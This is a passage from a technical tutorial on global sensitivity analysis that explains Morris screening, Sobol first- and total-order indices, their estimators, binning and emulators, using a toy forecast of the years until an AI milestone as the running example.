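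Morris screening can also miss an input that matters only under rare conditions. Suppose a limit on chip production delays the milestone only if four separate yes/no assumptions are all "yes", and each assumption has two equally likely levels on the grid. The limit then has an effect in one trajectory out of 16 on average, and there is about a 52 percent chance that it has no effect in any of ten trajectories. In that case, the forecaster would see the input at the origin of the plot and fix its value, even if the delay under those rare conditions were decades long.

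A forecaster can check for such mistakes by running the Monte Carlo simulation twice, once with the discarded inputs fixed and once with all of them varying. If the two distributions differ noticeably, at least one of the discarded inputs should go back in.

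## Sobol indices: dividing the variance among the inputs

The scaled derivatives left out the variance that comes from interactions, and Morris screening gave only a rough indication of it. Sobol's method accounts for the whole variance of 7.74 squared years. It splits the forecast into pieces that each depend on one input or one combination of inputs, then measures how much each piece varies.

### Splitting the forecast into pieces

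The pieces are calculated from conditional means, which are average outputs when some inputs have known values and the rest vary. E[T|G] is the average of T for a given value of G. Since p averages 1 and k averages 0.75, E[T|G] is 0.75 × G. A forecaster who knows only that the gap is 10 therefore expects the milestone in 7.5 years.

The simplest piece is a constant, the overall mean of 4.5 years. Each input then gets a piece that shows how far its conditional mean lies from that constant:

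f_G = E[T|G] − 4.5 = 0.75(G − 6)

A gap of 10 adds three years to the average forecast, and a gap of 2 takes three years off. Each pair of inputs gets a piece for whatever its conditional mean contains beyond the constant and the two single-input pieces:

f_Gp = E[T|G, p] − f_G − f_p − 4.5 = 0.75(G − 6)(p − 1)

This is the interaction between G and p. It lengthens the forecast when the gap is wide and progress is slow, or when the gap is narrow and progress is fast. It shortens the forecast in the other two cases. The piece for all three inputs is what remains of T after subtracting everything else.

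Run 3 of the Monte Carlo simulation had G = 9, p = 1.4 and k = 1, and its forecast was 12.6 years. The pieces add up to that number:

| Piece | Formula | Value in run 3 (years) | Variance over all runs | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 0.75(G − 6) | 2.25 | 3.00 | 0.388 |
| p | 4.5(p − 1) | 1.8 | 1.69 | 0.218 |
| k | 6(k − 0.75) | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.291 |
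| G and p | 0.75(G − 6)(p − 1) | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.032 |
| G and k | (G − 6)(k − 0.75) | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.043 |
| p and k | 6(p − 1)(k − 0.75) | 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.024 |
| G, p and k | (G − 6)(p − 1)(k − 0.75) | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| Total | G × p × k | 12.6 | 7.74 | 1 |

Without the interactions, the forecast in this run would have been about ten years.

There are infinitely many ways to write a function as a sum of this kind. Sobol makes the split unique by requiring every piece except the constant to average zero over each of its inputs. Statisticians call the result an ANOVA decomposition, after "analysis of variance". It is older than sensitivity analysis. *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* (Hoyt and Owen, 2020) traces it to Wassily Hoeffding, who used it in 1948 to study a class of statistical estimators. Sobol first used it in 1969, for numerical integration.

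### Why the variances add up

The variance of a sum equals the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of each pair of terms. When two terms both average zero, their covariance is the average of their product. The product of f_G and f_p is a constant times (G − 6)(p − 1). Because G and p are independent, the average of (G − 6)(p − 1) is the average of G − 6 times the average of p − 1. Both averages are zero, so the covariance is zero.

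The covariance is also zero when two pieces share an input. The product of f_G and f_Gp contains (G − 6)², which is never negative, but it also contains p − 1, which averages zero for any gap. Any two different pieces have at least one input that appears in only one of them, and averaging the product over that input gives zero. All the covariances are therefore zero, so only the variances remain.

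If the inputs were correlated, this division would no longer work. For example, if wide gaps tended to go with slow progress, f_G and f_p would rise and fall together, and their covariance would add variance that belongs to neither input alone.

Independent inputs can still interact. In the example, the gap and the pace of progress are independent, but they interact because slow progress adds more years when the gap is larger.

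### The first-order index

For any output Y and input X_i, the first-order index is

S_i = Var(E[Y|X_i]) / Var(Y)

The numerator measures how much the average output changes as X_i varies over its distribution. The input k gives only two conditional means, 6 years without a speed-up and 3 years with one. Each is 1.5 years from the overall mean, so their variance is 2.25, and S is 2.25 / 7.74, or 0.29.

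The index is also the share of the variance that the forecaster can expect to lose by learning X_i. As calculated earlier, the variance of T becomes 8.78 if k turns out to be 1 and 2.19 if it turns out to be 0.5. The average of the two is 5.49, which is 2.25 below the original variance. This follows from the law of total variance, which *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) uses to justify the interpretation:

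Var(Y) = Var(E[Y|X_i]) + E[Var(Y|X_i)]

The last term is the average variance that remains once X_i is known, so the other term on the right is the average reduction in variance.

Interactions don't count towards S because learning one input doesn't reduce their variance on average. If the forecaster learns that k is 1, the piece for G and k becomes 0.25(G − 6), which still varies with G.

### The total-order index

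The total-order index asks how much uncertainty an input would leave behind if it were the only thing the forecaster didn't know:

ST_i = E[Var(Y|X_~i)] / Var(Y)

where X_~i means every input except X_i. Suppose the forecaster learned G and p but not k. The forecast would be either G × p or half of that, with equal chance, so its variance would be (G × p / 4)². Averaged over all values of G and p, this is 2.80, and ST is 2.80 / 7.74, or 0.36. Adding the shares of all the pieces that contain k gives the same result: 0.291 + 0.043 + 0.024 + 0.004.

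S and ST differ for k because the speed-up doesn't always save the same amount of time. It saves half of G × p, which is three years on average but can be as little as six months or as much as seven and a half years. S depends only on the average saving, while ST depends on the average squared saving, which is larger when the savings vary. According to *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021), a large gap between an input's two indices indicates strong interactions, while nearly equal indices mean the input has none.

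Earlier, fixing k at its mean reduced the variance from 7.74 to 4.94. That reduction is exactly the 2.80 calculated here for the total-order index, because T is linear in k. If a model is not linear in an input, fixing that input at its mean could change the variance by a different amount.

### Indices for the three-factor example

When a model multiplies independent inputs, the indices depend only on each input's squared coefficient of variation, c, which is its variance divided by its squared mean:

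c_G = 5.33 / 36 = 0.148  c_p = 0.083 / 1 = 0.083  c_k = 0.0625 / 0.5625 = 0.111

The variance of T divided by its squared mean is then

(1 + c_G)(1 + c_p)(1 + c_k) − 1 = 0.382

Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each piece of the decomposition, such as c_G for the gap alone and c_G × c_p for its interaction with the pace of progress. For G, the indices are

S_G = c_G / 0.382  ST_G = c_G(1 + c_p)(1 + c_k) / 0.382

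and the formulas for p and k have the same form.

| Input | c | S | ST | ST − S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.148 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| p | 0.083 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| k | 0.111 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Sum | | 0.90 | 1.11 | 0.21 |

The first-order indices add up to 0.90, and interactions make up the other 0.10. The total-order indices add up to more than 1 because each interaction contributes to the index of every input involved. The interaction between G and p, for example, is part of both ST_G and ST_p, and the three-way interaction is part of all three indices. A pie chart of the total-order indices would therefore be misleading.

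Hoyt and Owen call the sum of the total-order indices the mean dimension. It is the average number of inputs in a piece, with each piece weighted by its variance. The mean dimension is 1 for a model without interactions and d for a model that consists only of an interaction among all d inputs. The example has a mean dimension of 1.11, so it is close to additive. Hoyt and Owen also estimated the mean dimension of a neural network that recognises handwritten digits from 784 pixels. For the values just before the network's final step, the mean dimension ranged from 1.35 to 2.0, which suggests that the network mostly uses pixels one, two or three at a time.

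Even a nearly additive model can go badly wrong without its interactions. Keeping only the constant and the single-input pieces of T gives

0.75G + 4.5p + 6k − 9

This formula reproduces 90 percent of the variance, but a forecaster interested in very early dates could not use it. When all three inputs are at their lowest values, it gives a date for the milestone more than two years before the forecast was made, while T gives a date half a year after.

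Splitting the variance among n inputs gives 2^n − 1 indices, which is 7 for three inputs, 1,023 for ten and more than eight billion for 33. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* recommends estimating indices only for single inputs and pairs of inputs, because higher-order indices take too much computation and are hard to interpret. Saltelli and colleagues recommend reporting S and ST for every input, which makes 20 numbers for ten inputs. This pair of indices is still common, and *Structured Neural Chaos* (2026) defines both in the same way.

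### Prioritising inputs and fixing them

A forecaster who can investigate only one input should choose the one with the highest S. In the example this is the gap, and learning its value would remove 39 percent of the variance on average. Saltelli and colleagues call such a choice "a gamble", because another input might turn out to have a value that narrows the forecast more.

Learning both G and k would remove 0.39 + 0.29 + 0.04, or 72 percent of the variance. The last term is their interaction, which also disappears once both are known. The remaining 28 percent is the total-order index of p. Learning G and k would be enough, on average, to bring the standard deviation down from 2.8 years to about 1.5, while learning either other pair would not. Saltelli and colleagues treat this as a separate task, in which the analyst tries to bring the variance below a set limit by learning as few inputs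 as possible. They suggest starting with the inputs that have the highest total-order indices, since this also has a good chance of removing interactions.

The forecaster can hold an input constant if its ST is near zero. If ST is exactly zero, the input has no effect at all, because ST is an average of variances, and since variances can't be negative, their average is zero only if they all are.

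In practice ST is rarely zero, so the forecaster needs to know how small it must be before they can fix the input. Sobol′ measures the error of a simplified model by its average squared difference from the original, divided by the variance of the original. On this scale, a forecaster who ignored the model and always answered 4.5 years would have an error of 1. Sobol′ proved that fixing an input produces an error of at least ST. If the forecaster fixes the input at a random point in its range, the error is more likely than not to be less than three times ST.

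An input with an ST of 0.01 is therefore probably safe to fix, but p is not. Fixing p at its mean gives an error of 0.28, the smallest possible. Fixing it at 0.5, the optimistic end of its range, gives an error of 1.11, so the simplified model would do worse than always predicting 4.5 years.

Small indices can also add up. Sobol′ analyzed a product of eight inputs, two of them strong and six weak. The strong inputs have first-order indices of 0.329 each and an interaction index of 0.110, while each weak input has a first-order index of 0.021 and a total-order index of about 0.04. Any one weak input could be fixed with little effect, but the six as a group have a total-order index of 0.23, because the strong inputs and their interaction account for only 77 percent of the variance. A forecaster who plans to fix several inputs should calculate the total-order index for all of them together.

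### Inputs that matter only in combination

An input with a low S and a high ST has little effect on the average output but a large effect in combination with other inputs. The extreme case is

Y = X₁ × X₂

where the inputs are independent and both have a mean of zero. If the forecaster learns X₁, the average of Y is X₁ times the mean of X₂, which is zero. The conditional mean never moves, so S is 0 for X₁, and by the same argument for X₂. But if X₂ is known and X₁ is not, all of the variance remains on average, so ST is 1 for both inputs. The whole variance comes from their interaction.

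In a forecast, X₁ could be how much more or less computing power than planned a developer gives to a new training method, and X₂ how much better or worse that method is than the old one. Their product is the resulting gain or loss in progress. Knowing that the new method got extra computing power doesn't help predict whether progress will be faster unless the forecaster also knows whether the method is better. Someone who ranked inputs by S would investigate neither, although learning both would remove all the uncertainty.

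In a less extreme example from Saltelli and colleagues, the output is a weighted sum of four quantities that each average zero, and both the quantities and their weights are uncertain. The four weights all have an S of 0, but one of them has an ST of 0.58. The first-order indices of all eight inputs add up to 0.20, so four-fifths of the variance comes from interactions between the quantities and their weights.

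How much two inputs interact depends on their distributions as well as on the equation. T is also a product, but its interactions are small because the standard deviation of each input is well below its mean. If X₁ and X₂ both had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, their interaction would make up 4 percent of the variance of Y. With a mean of 0.1 and the same standard deviation, it would make up 82 percent.

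### Plotting the conditional mean

Sobol indices are calculated from squared deviations, so they can't show whether raising an input makes the forecast date earlier or later. Suppose the forecaster replaced k with a speed multiplier that is 1 without a speed-up and 2 with one. Raising k delays the milestone, while raising the multiplier makes it arrive sooner. S is 0.29 in both cases, because either number gives the same information.

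A plot of the conditional mean shows the direction of an input's effect, which Sobol indices do not. It shows the average output at each value of one input while the others vary over their distributions. In the example, the average forecast rises in a straight line from 1.5 to 7.5 years as G goes from 2 to 10, and from 2.25 to 6.75 years as p goes from 0.5 to 1.5. For k the plot has only two points, 3 years and 6 years. A tornado chart shows similar ranges, but it holds the other inputs at a baseline instead of averaging over them.

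The forecaster can draw these plots from the existing Monte Carlo runs by sorting the runs by one input, cutting them into slices and averaging the output in each slice. The index S is the variance of the plotted curve divided by the variance of the output, so it is zero when the curve is flat and high when the curve is steep over a wide distribution of the input.

The plot also shows the shape of the conditional mean, which no single number can describe. For the delay model D = 3(x − ½)² from the section on Morris screening, the conditional mean is U-shaped, with its minimum at x = ½. The plot would also distinguish a jump from a gradual slope, even when both have the same S.

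An input can affect the output even when its curve is flat. For Y = X₁ × X₂, the conditional mean of Y given X₁ is a horizontal line at zero, but the scatterplot of Y against X₁ looks like a bow tie, because the outputs are close together when X₁ is near zero and spread out as it moves away. The forecaster should look at the scatterplot as well as the curve, particularly when ST is much larger than S.

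The forecaster can show an interaction directly by drawing one curve for each value of a second input. As the gap widens from 2 to 10, the average forecast rises from 2 to 10 years without a speed-up, but only from 1 to 5 years with one. The curves would be parallel if G and k didn't interact. They move apart because a speed-up shortens the average forecast by one year when the gap is 2 and by five years when it is 10.

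### Early dates and wrong forecasts

The indices describe the variance of the whole forecast, so they don't show which inputs push it past a threshold. Saltelli and colleagues suggest Monte Carlo filtering for this. The analyst separates the runs that cross the threshold from those that don't, then compares the inputs of the two groups. In the example, about 17 percent of runs reach the milestone within two years, and k is 0.5 in 86 percent of those, compared with half of all runs. A very early arrival therefore depends heavily on a speed-up from AI-run research, which the S of 0.29 doesn't show.

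The indices also can't show whether the forecast is right. If the forecaster multiplied every result by three, the average date would move from 4.5 years away to 13.5, and every index would stay the same. The indices divide up the uncertainty the forecaster put into the model. If the true gap G is 14 orders of magnitude, outside the assumed range of 2 to 10, its S of 0.39 still correctly describes the model. But learning the true gap would move the forecast to a date the forecaster had thought very unlikely or impossible.

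## Estimating Sobol indices from model runs

The indices for the three-factor example came from a formula. Most forecast models are too complicated for that, so analysts estimate the indices from model runs. In the direct approach, an analyst would hold the gap G at one value, run the model, say, 1,024 times to find the average forecast, repeat this for 1,024 values of G, and then do the same for every other input. With 33 inputs, this takes 34.6 million runs, or 400 days at one second per run, while the standard design needs 35,840 runs.

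### Two samples and their mixtures

The analyst draws two independent samples of the inputs, A and B. Each is a table with N rows, one per run, and one column per input. For each input, the analyst then copies A and replaces that input's column with the one from B. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* calls this the pick-freeze scheme.

Here is one row of the design for the three-factor example:

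| Run | G | p | k | T (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1.2 | 1 | 4.8 |
| B | 8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| A with G from B | 8 | 1.2 | 1 | 9.6 |
| A with p from B | 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 3.2 |
| A with k from B | 4 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 2.4 |

With d inputs, a row takes d + 2 runs, so the total is

N(d + 2)

At N = 1,024, this is 10,240 runs for 8 inputs and 35,840 for 33. At one second per run, the 35,840 runs take about ten hours. They are about a hundred times as many as ten Morris trajectories require. The runs don't depend on each other, so they can be split among several computers.

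### Jansen's estimators

Two formulas published by Jansen in 1999 turn these outputs into indices. Writing A_i for "A with input i from B" and V for the variance of the output, they are

ST_i ≈ (1/2N) × Σ [T(A) − T(A_i)]² / V

S_i ≈ 1 − (1/2N) × Σ [T(B) − T(A_i)]² / V

where the sums run over the N rows. Analysts can estimate V from the outputs of A and B together, as *Sampling from Gaussian Processes* (2025) does.

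Both formulas use the fact that the squared difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is, on average, twice the variance. For the total-order index of G, the two runs have the same p and k but independent gaps. Half the squared difference between their outputs therefore estimates the variance G would still cause if the forecaster knew p and k. Taking the mean over the rows averages over the sampled values of p and k, which gives the numerator of ST.

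The runs in the formula for S have only the gap, G, in common. Half their squared difference estimates the variance that p and k would still cause if the forecaster knew G. Dividing by V gives the share of the variance that remains after learning G, and subtracting that from 1 gives the share that disappears.

The row above contributes

to ST_G: ½ × (4.8 − 9.6)² / 7.74 = 1.49

to S_G: 1 − ½ × (3.2 − 9.6)² / 7.74 = −1.65

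Neither number could be a true index, but the averages over many rows approach 0.47 and 0.39. The typical error of each estimate is about 0.1 with 100 random rows and about 0.03 with 1,024. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

*A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (2020) calls Jansen's formula for ST current best practice and uses it to calculate reference values for testing other formulas. *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026) uses both formulas on the grounds that they are more stable than the alternatives, particularly for strongly nonlinear models. For S, however, there is a good case for another formula.

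### Why small indices can come out negative

Suppose the forecaster adds a fourth input that has no effect on T. Replacing its column changes nothing, so T(A) and T(A_i) are equal in every row, and the estimate of ST is exactly zero. The estimate of S is less accurate because it compares two unrelated runs. Half their squared difference equals V on average but not in any particular sample, so the estimate is slightly above or below zero. With random sampling, the typical error is 1/√N, or 0.03 at N = 1,024, and about half of all samples give a negative value.

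This error is also the same for every irrelevant input, because the formula compares the same pairs of outputs for each. Twenty irrelevant inputs could all get an S of 0.03 and together appear to explain 60 percent of the variance.

An alternative formula for S avoids this problem:

S_i ≈ (1/N) × Σ T(B) × [T(A_i) − T(A)] / V

For an irrelevant input, the difference in brackets is zero in every row, so the estimate is zero too. *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020) describes a version of this formula as accurate for small first-order indices. In *sensobol*, Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021) combine it with Jansen's formula for ST as the default in their software. For G in the three-factor example, the formula above has a typical error of about 0.06 at N = 1,024, twice that of Jansen's formula. Subtracting the average output from every T(B) beforehand reduces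 the error to about 0.03, so this version seems the better choice.

Even this formula can give a negative index for an input with a weak effect. Either formula for S can also give a value above ST, although the true S can't exceed the true ST. A small negative value usually means the true index is too close to zero to measure with so few runs. A value such as −0.3 suggests that N is far too small or that the rows of the tables no longer match.

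If a model draws its own random numbers while it runs, T(A) and T(A_i) will differ even when the input is irrelevant. The analyst can prevent this by using one random seed for all runs from the same row.

### Spreading the points evenly

Random points form clusters and leave parts of the input range empty. A quasi-random sequence, such as the one Sobol′ published in 1967, places each new point away from the earlier ones, so the sample fills the range more evenly. The sequence consists of numbers between 0 and 1, which the analyst converts to input values. For the gap, a number u becomes 2 + 8u. For the speed-up factor, numbers below 0.5 become 0.5 and the rest become 1.

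A and B have to come from a single sequence with 2d columns, the first d for A and the rest for B, because generating a d-column sequence twice would make the two samples identical. Sobol′ sequences cover the space most evenly when the number of rows is a power of two, so N is often 1,024 rather than 1,000.

Puy and colleagues consider quasi-random numbers the safest choice for a model whose behaviour is unknown. They add that ordinary random numbers may give more accurate estimates when interactions among many inputs matter, and that Latin hypercube sampling does better for some models. Latin hypercube sampling divides each input's range into N equally likely slices and takes one value from each.

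### Checking the accuracy

A bootstrap shows how much the indices depend on which rows happen to be in the sample, and it needs no additional model runs. It draws N rows at random from the existing N, allowing repeats and keeping each row's d + 2 outputs together, then recalculates the indices. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the values for each index form its interval.

Puy and colleagues tried this on a standard test function that multiplies eight inputs. They used 10,240 runs and quasi-random sampling. Because the exact indices follow from the formula for the function, we can compare them with the estimates for the four strongest inputs:

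| Input | S: estimate (95% interval) | S: exact | ST: estimate (95% interval) | ST: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.724 (0.584 to 0.854) | 0.716 | 0.799 (0.728 to 0.868) | 0.787 |
| 2 | 0.184 (0.110 to 0.261) | 0.179 | 0.243 (0.217 to 0.269) | 0.242 |
| 3 | 0.025 (−0.005 to 0.054) | 0.024 | 0.035 (0.030 to 0.039) | 0.034 |
| 4 | 0.010 (−0.007 to 0.025) | 0.007 | 0.011 (0.009 to 0.012) | 0.010 |

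The errors in the estimates are much smaller than the widths of their intervals. S for the first input is off by less than 0.01, but its interval extends about 0.13 in each direction. This is probably because the bootstrap treats the rows as independent, while quasi-random points compensate for one another. Repeating the analysis with several differently randomised sequences and comparing the results gives a more realistic interval, but requires more runs.

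Puy and colleagues also estimate the indices of a dummy input, which has no effect, and count a real input as influential only if its interval lies above the dummy's index. Only the first two inputs matter by this test. The test seems too strict for total-order indices. With Jansen's formula, an irrelevant input gets an ST of exactly zero, so the third input's interval of 0.030 to 0.039 shows that it has a small effect.

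To check convergence, analysts can calculate the indices from the first 256 rows, then from 512 and 1,024, and see whether they stabilize. The ranking of the most influential inputs often stabilizes long before the second decimal place of the indices does. If the first-order indices of independent inputs add up to clearly more than 1, the sample is too small. Heavy-tailed inputs need particular care. Puy and colleagues warn that a lognormal distribution can produce outliers that seriously bias the indices in a small sample, and forecasters often use lognormals for quantities they know only to within a factor of ten.

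Analysts rarely have to program these steps themselves. Puy and colleagues wrote *sensobol* for R. They also list SALib for Python, which includes both Morris's and Sobol's methods, and UQLab and SAFE for MATLAB.

### Binning the runs that already exist

A forecaster who has already run a Monte Carlo simulation can estimate first-order indices without running the model again. The method uses the same slices as the plot of the conditional mean, which *Simple binning algorithm and SimDec visualization for comprehensive sensitivity analysis* (2023) calls bins. The estimate of S is the variance of the bin averages divided by the variance of all the outputs. The same set of runs is used for every input, so the number of runs doesn't have to be multiplied by the number of inputs. Readers can also make these estimates if the forecaster publishes the inputs and output of each run.

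The result is biased upwards. An average of n runs has a sampling error, and these errors make the bin averages vary even if the input does nothing. When bins are narrow and contain n runs each, the estimate is too high by about

(1 − S) / n

With 1,000 runs in 50 bins, each bin holds n = 20 runs. The estimated index is then about 0.05 instead of zero for an irrelevant input, and 0.42 instead of 0.39 for G. With ten bins, the bias falls to 0.01 for the irrelevant input and 0.006 for G.

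Wide bins cause the opposite error because they leave out any change in the conditional mean within a bin. When the conditional mean is a straight line, as it is for G, using M bins lowers the estimated index by a fraction 1/M², which is 1 percent with ten bins and 6 percent with four.

The forecaster can remove the upward bias by averaging the variance within the bins instead, dividing it by the total variance, and subtracting the result from 1. Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, used this version for neural networks with more than 10,000 inputs. They found that the usual choice of equally likely bins can cause significant errors even in large samples. In a test with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 runs, noise also made hundreds of indices that should have been almost zero add up to far more than 1.

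In practice, binning gives only first-order indices. To estimate ST for G, the forecaster would need groups of runs with nearly the same values of every other input, and an ordinary sample contains hardly any. With 33 inputs, splitting each of the other 32 in half makes more than four billion bins, nearly all of them empty. Methods for estimating total-order indices from existing runs exist, but Portone and colleagues say they need far more samples. A forecaster can therefore use binning to choose which inputs to investigate first, but not to decide which are safe to fix.

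### Replacing a slow model with an emulator

If one run takes an hour, even 10,240 runs would take more than a year on one computer. The analyst can instead run the model a few hundred times and fit an emulator, a fast statistical approximation, to the results. *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels* (Panin, 2019) divides the work into choosing the inputs, running the model, fitting and testing the emulator, and calculating the indices from it.

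A Gaussian process emulator predicts the output for new inputs from the outputs of known runs, giving the most weight to runs with similar inputs. It also gives each prediction a standard deviation, which grows with the distance from the known runs.

A polynomial chaos emulator is a sum of polynomials chosen so that their variances add up, like the pieces of Sobol's decomposition. The indices then follow directly from the coefficients. For the three-factor example, let g, q and h be the distances of G, p and k from their means, measured in standard deviations. The forecast is exactly

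T = 4.5 + 1.73g + 1.30q + 1.50h + 0.50gq + 0.58gh + 0.43qh + 0.17gqh

The squared coefficient of g is 3.00, and dividing it by 7.74 gives an S of 0.39. This model is a polynomial with only eight coefficients, so eight well-chosen runs would be enough to find them all. Most models aren't polynomials, so their emulators need more runs and remain approximate.

Panin distinguishes two sources of error in the indices, the emulator's own error and the sampling error that arises when the analyst can't calculate the indices exactly. Running the emulator a million times removes nearly all of the sampling error but none of the emulator's error, so the indices can look very precise and still be wrong. According to Panin's results, emulators improve quickly with additional model runs if the output is a smooth function of a few inputs. A forecast that jumps when AI-run research crosses a threshold would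 probably be much harder to approximate.

Gaussian processes let analysts measure the emulator's error. *Calculations of Sobol indices for the Gaussian process metamodel* (2008) constructs confidence intervals for the indices from the uncertainty of the predictions. *Global sensitivity analysis based on Gaussian-process metamodelling for complex biomechanical problems* (2022) fits a Gaussian process to 200 runs and generates 500 versions of it, all consistent with those runs. If the indices differ a lot between versions, analysts need more model runs. A separate bootstrap measures the sampling error.

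### An emulator for a climate-economy model

Economists use integrated assessment models, which link the economy to the climate, to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage that one more tonne of emissions causes. Friedl, Kübler and colleagues (2021), in *Deep uncertainty quantification*, studied a model in which a planner gradually learns how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. They note that solving such a model once can take more than 100,000 processor hours, and that Sobol indices typically require thousands of solutions.

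They used two approximations to avoid this. First, they trained a neural network to solve the model for all values of the uncertain inputs at once, which took about four hours on a laptop. They then calculated the social cost of carbon for 200 combinations of inputs and fitted a Gaussian process emulator to the results. The first 100 combinations came from a Latin hypercube, and they added the others one at a time where they would reduce the emulator's uncertainty most. To test the emulator, they left out each combination in turn and predicted it from the rest. They calculated the indices from 1,000 samples. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes the same method and says that such an emulator takes so little computation that it can be run millions of times.

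Of the six uncertain inputs, the planner's initial estimate of the climate's response contributed most to the variance of the social cost of carbon, followed by the severity of economic damage from warming. The climate estimate ranked first in 2020, 2050 and 2100, even in the version of the model where the planner learns. Changing the planner's risk aversion had almost no effect on the average social cost of carbon.

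The November 2023 draft marks these results as preliminary. Friedl and colleagues chose the input ranges subjectively and left out climate tipping points, so the ranking can't show how much tipping points matter. The draft also contradicts itself about whether learning raises or lowers the social cost of carbon. This is a reason to be careful with the economic findings, but it doesn't undermine the demonstration that 200 well-chosen points can replace thousands of solutions.

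### A practical order of work

If a model runs in a millisecond, 35,840 runs take 36 seconds, and the forecaster can estimate all the indices straight away. If a model with 33 inputs takes a second per run, it makes sense to begin with Morris screening, which takes 680 runs for 20 trajectories. Suppose eight inputs turn out to have large effects after scaling by their standard deviations. The forecaster fixes the other 25 at central values and estimates S and ST for the eight with 10,240 runs. The forecaster then checks the bootstrap intervals and doubles N if they are too wide to support the ranking.

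The last step is to check the 25 fixed inputs as a group. The forecaster draws new samples A and B of all 33 inputs, makes a copy of A in which the 25 inputs' columns come from B, and applies Jansen's formula for ST to A and the copy. This takes another 2,048 runs and gives the group's total-order index, which should be close to zero. The whole procedure takes 12,968 runs, or about 3.6 hours instead of ten.

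Alternatively, the forecaster can let the 25 inputs vary and treat them as a single ninth input. Estimating the indices then takes 11,264 runs, which also give the group's ST, so no separate check is necessary.

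## When the ranking changes: the output chosen, the ranges assumed and correlated inputs

In the three-factor example, the gap has the largest Sobol index, followed by the speed-up factor and then the pace of progress. That ranking applies when the output is the number of years until the milestone, the inputs follow the distributions the forecaster chose, and the inputs are independent. Changing any of these conditions can change the ranking, even if the equation stays the same.

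### Years, logarithms and yes/no questions

The same simulation can produce a number of years, the logarithm of that number, or the answer to a question such as whether the milestone comes within three years. For the yes/no question, each run counts as 1 if T is at most 3 and as 0 otherwise. The mean of this output is the probability of a "yes", which is 0.36. The first-order indices are:

| Output | G | p | k | Interactions |
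|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Logarithm of years | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Within 3 years | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.35 |

Interactions vanish on the log scale because ln T = ln G + ln p + ln k. A speed-up that halves T always subtracts 0.69 from ln T, however many years it saves. A forecaster who analyses ln T therefore treats the difference between one and two years as equal to the difference between five and ten.

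Interactions are larger for the yes/no output because an input can change the answer only if the other inputs bring the forecast close to the deadline. For example, a speed-up halves the forecast of G × p years, so it changes the answer only if G × p is between 3 and 6, which happens in 40 percent of cases. Below 3, the milestone comes in time without the speed-up, and above 6 it is late even with it. The total-order indices for this output are 0.66 for G, 0.46 for p and 0.43 for k, so p ranks above k even though p has a lower first-order index.

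The deadline matters too. If it is two years, the first-order index of k is only 0.11, even though 86 percent of the runs that meet the deadline have a speed-up. The index is low because learning that there will be a speed-up raises the probability of a "yes" only from 17 to 30 percent. A speed-up is almost necessary to meet such an early deadline but far from sufficient, and the total-order index of k, 0.44, reflects this better. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) calls indices of a yes/no output like this one "target Sobol' indices".

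Restating an input doesn't change its importance, as replacing k with a speed multiplier showed. Owen and Prieur (2016) prove this for a related measure in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, and their argument also covers Sobol indices. But the forecaster has to convert the input's distribution too. If p is uniform from 0.5 to 1.5, its reciprocal runs from 0.67 to 2 but isn't uniform.

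Even for one output, the importance of interactions depends on the size of the change. *Mind the Assumptions* (Borgonovo, 2022) analyses a formula for the best size of a stock order, which depends on monthly demand, the cost of setting up an order and the price of each item. The first-order indices add up to 0.99, so the model looks additive. But if all three inputs rise from their lowest to their highest values, the order grows by 151 units, and the interaction between demand and set-up cost contributes about 70 of them. Other interactions cancel much of that contribution.

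The best output to analyse is usually the one that a decision depends on. If a government needs three years to prepare, the analysis should show which inputs most affect whether it will have three years. If a model has several milestones, the analyst also has to choose among them, because an input can bring one milestone closer and delay another.

### Forecasts that include "never"

Suppose the forecaster adds a 10 percent chance that progress stalls and the milestone never comes. About one run in ten then gives an infinite number of years. The mean and variance of T are no longer finite, so the Sobol indices are undefined.

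The forecaster could replace "never" with a cutoff, such as 50 years, but the results then depend on the cutoff:

| Value used for "never" | Standard deviation (years) | S for stalling | S for G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 5.3 | 0.76 | 0.085 |
| 50 years | 13.9 | 0.96 | 0.013 |
| 100 years | 28.8 | 0.99 | 0.003 |

A forecaster could make the gap look about thirty times less important just by entering 100 instead of 20. Leaving out the "never" runs restores the original indices, but they then describe the date only for runs that reach the milestone, and the analysis ignores the possibility of stalling.

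Growth rates near zero cause a similar problem that is easier to overlook. Suppose the forecaster replaces p with a rate of progress, v, that is uniform between 0 and 2 orders of magnitude per year, so that T = G × k / v. Every run gives a finite T, but the variance of T is infinite because the rare runs with a tiny v give enormous values. The variance computed from the runs is still finite, but it tends to jump whenever a new run draws an even smaller v.

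Excluding the slowest rates makes the variance finite but again makes it depend on the cutoff. The standard deviation is 9 years if the minimum v is 0.1, 34 years if the minimum is 0.01, and 112 years if the minimum is 0.001. Across these cases, the first-order index of G falls from 0.09 to 0.02 to 0.003. These minimums exclude at most 5 percent of the original range, so the median forecast hardly changes.

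Taking logarithms solves the problem with growth rates. With v uniform down to zero, the variance of ln T is finite, and the indices are 0.76 for v, 0.15 for G and 0.09 for k. Taking logarithms doesn't help when T is infinite ("never"), because ln T is then infinite too.

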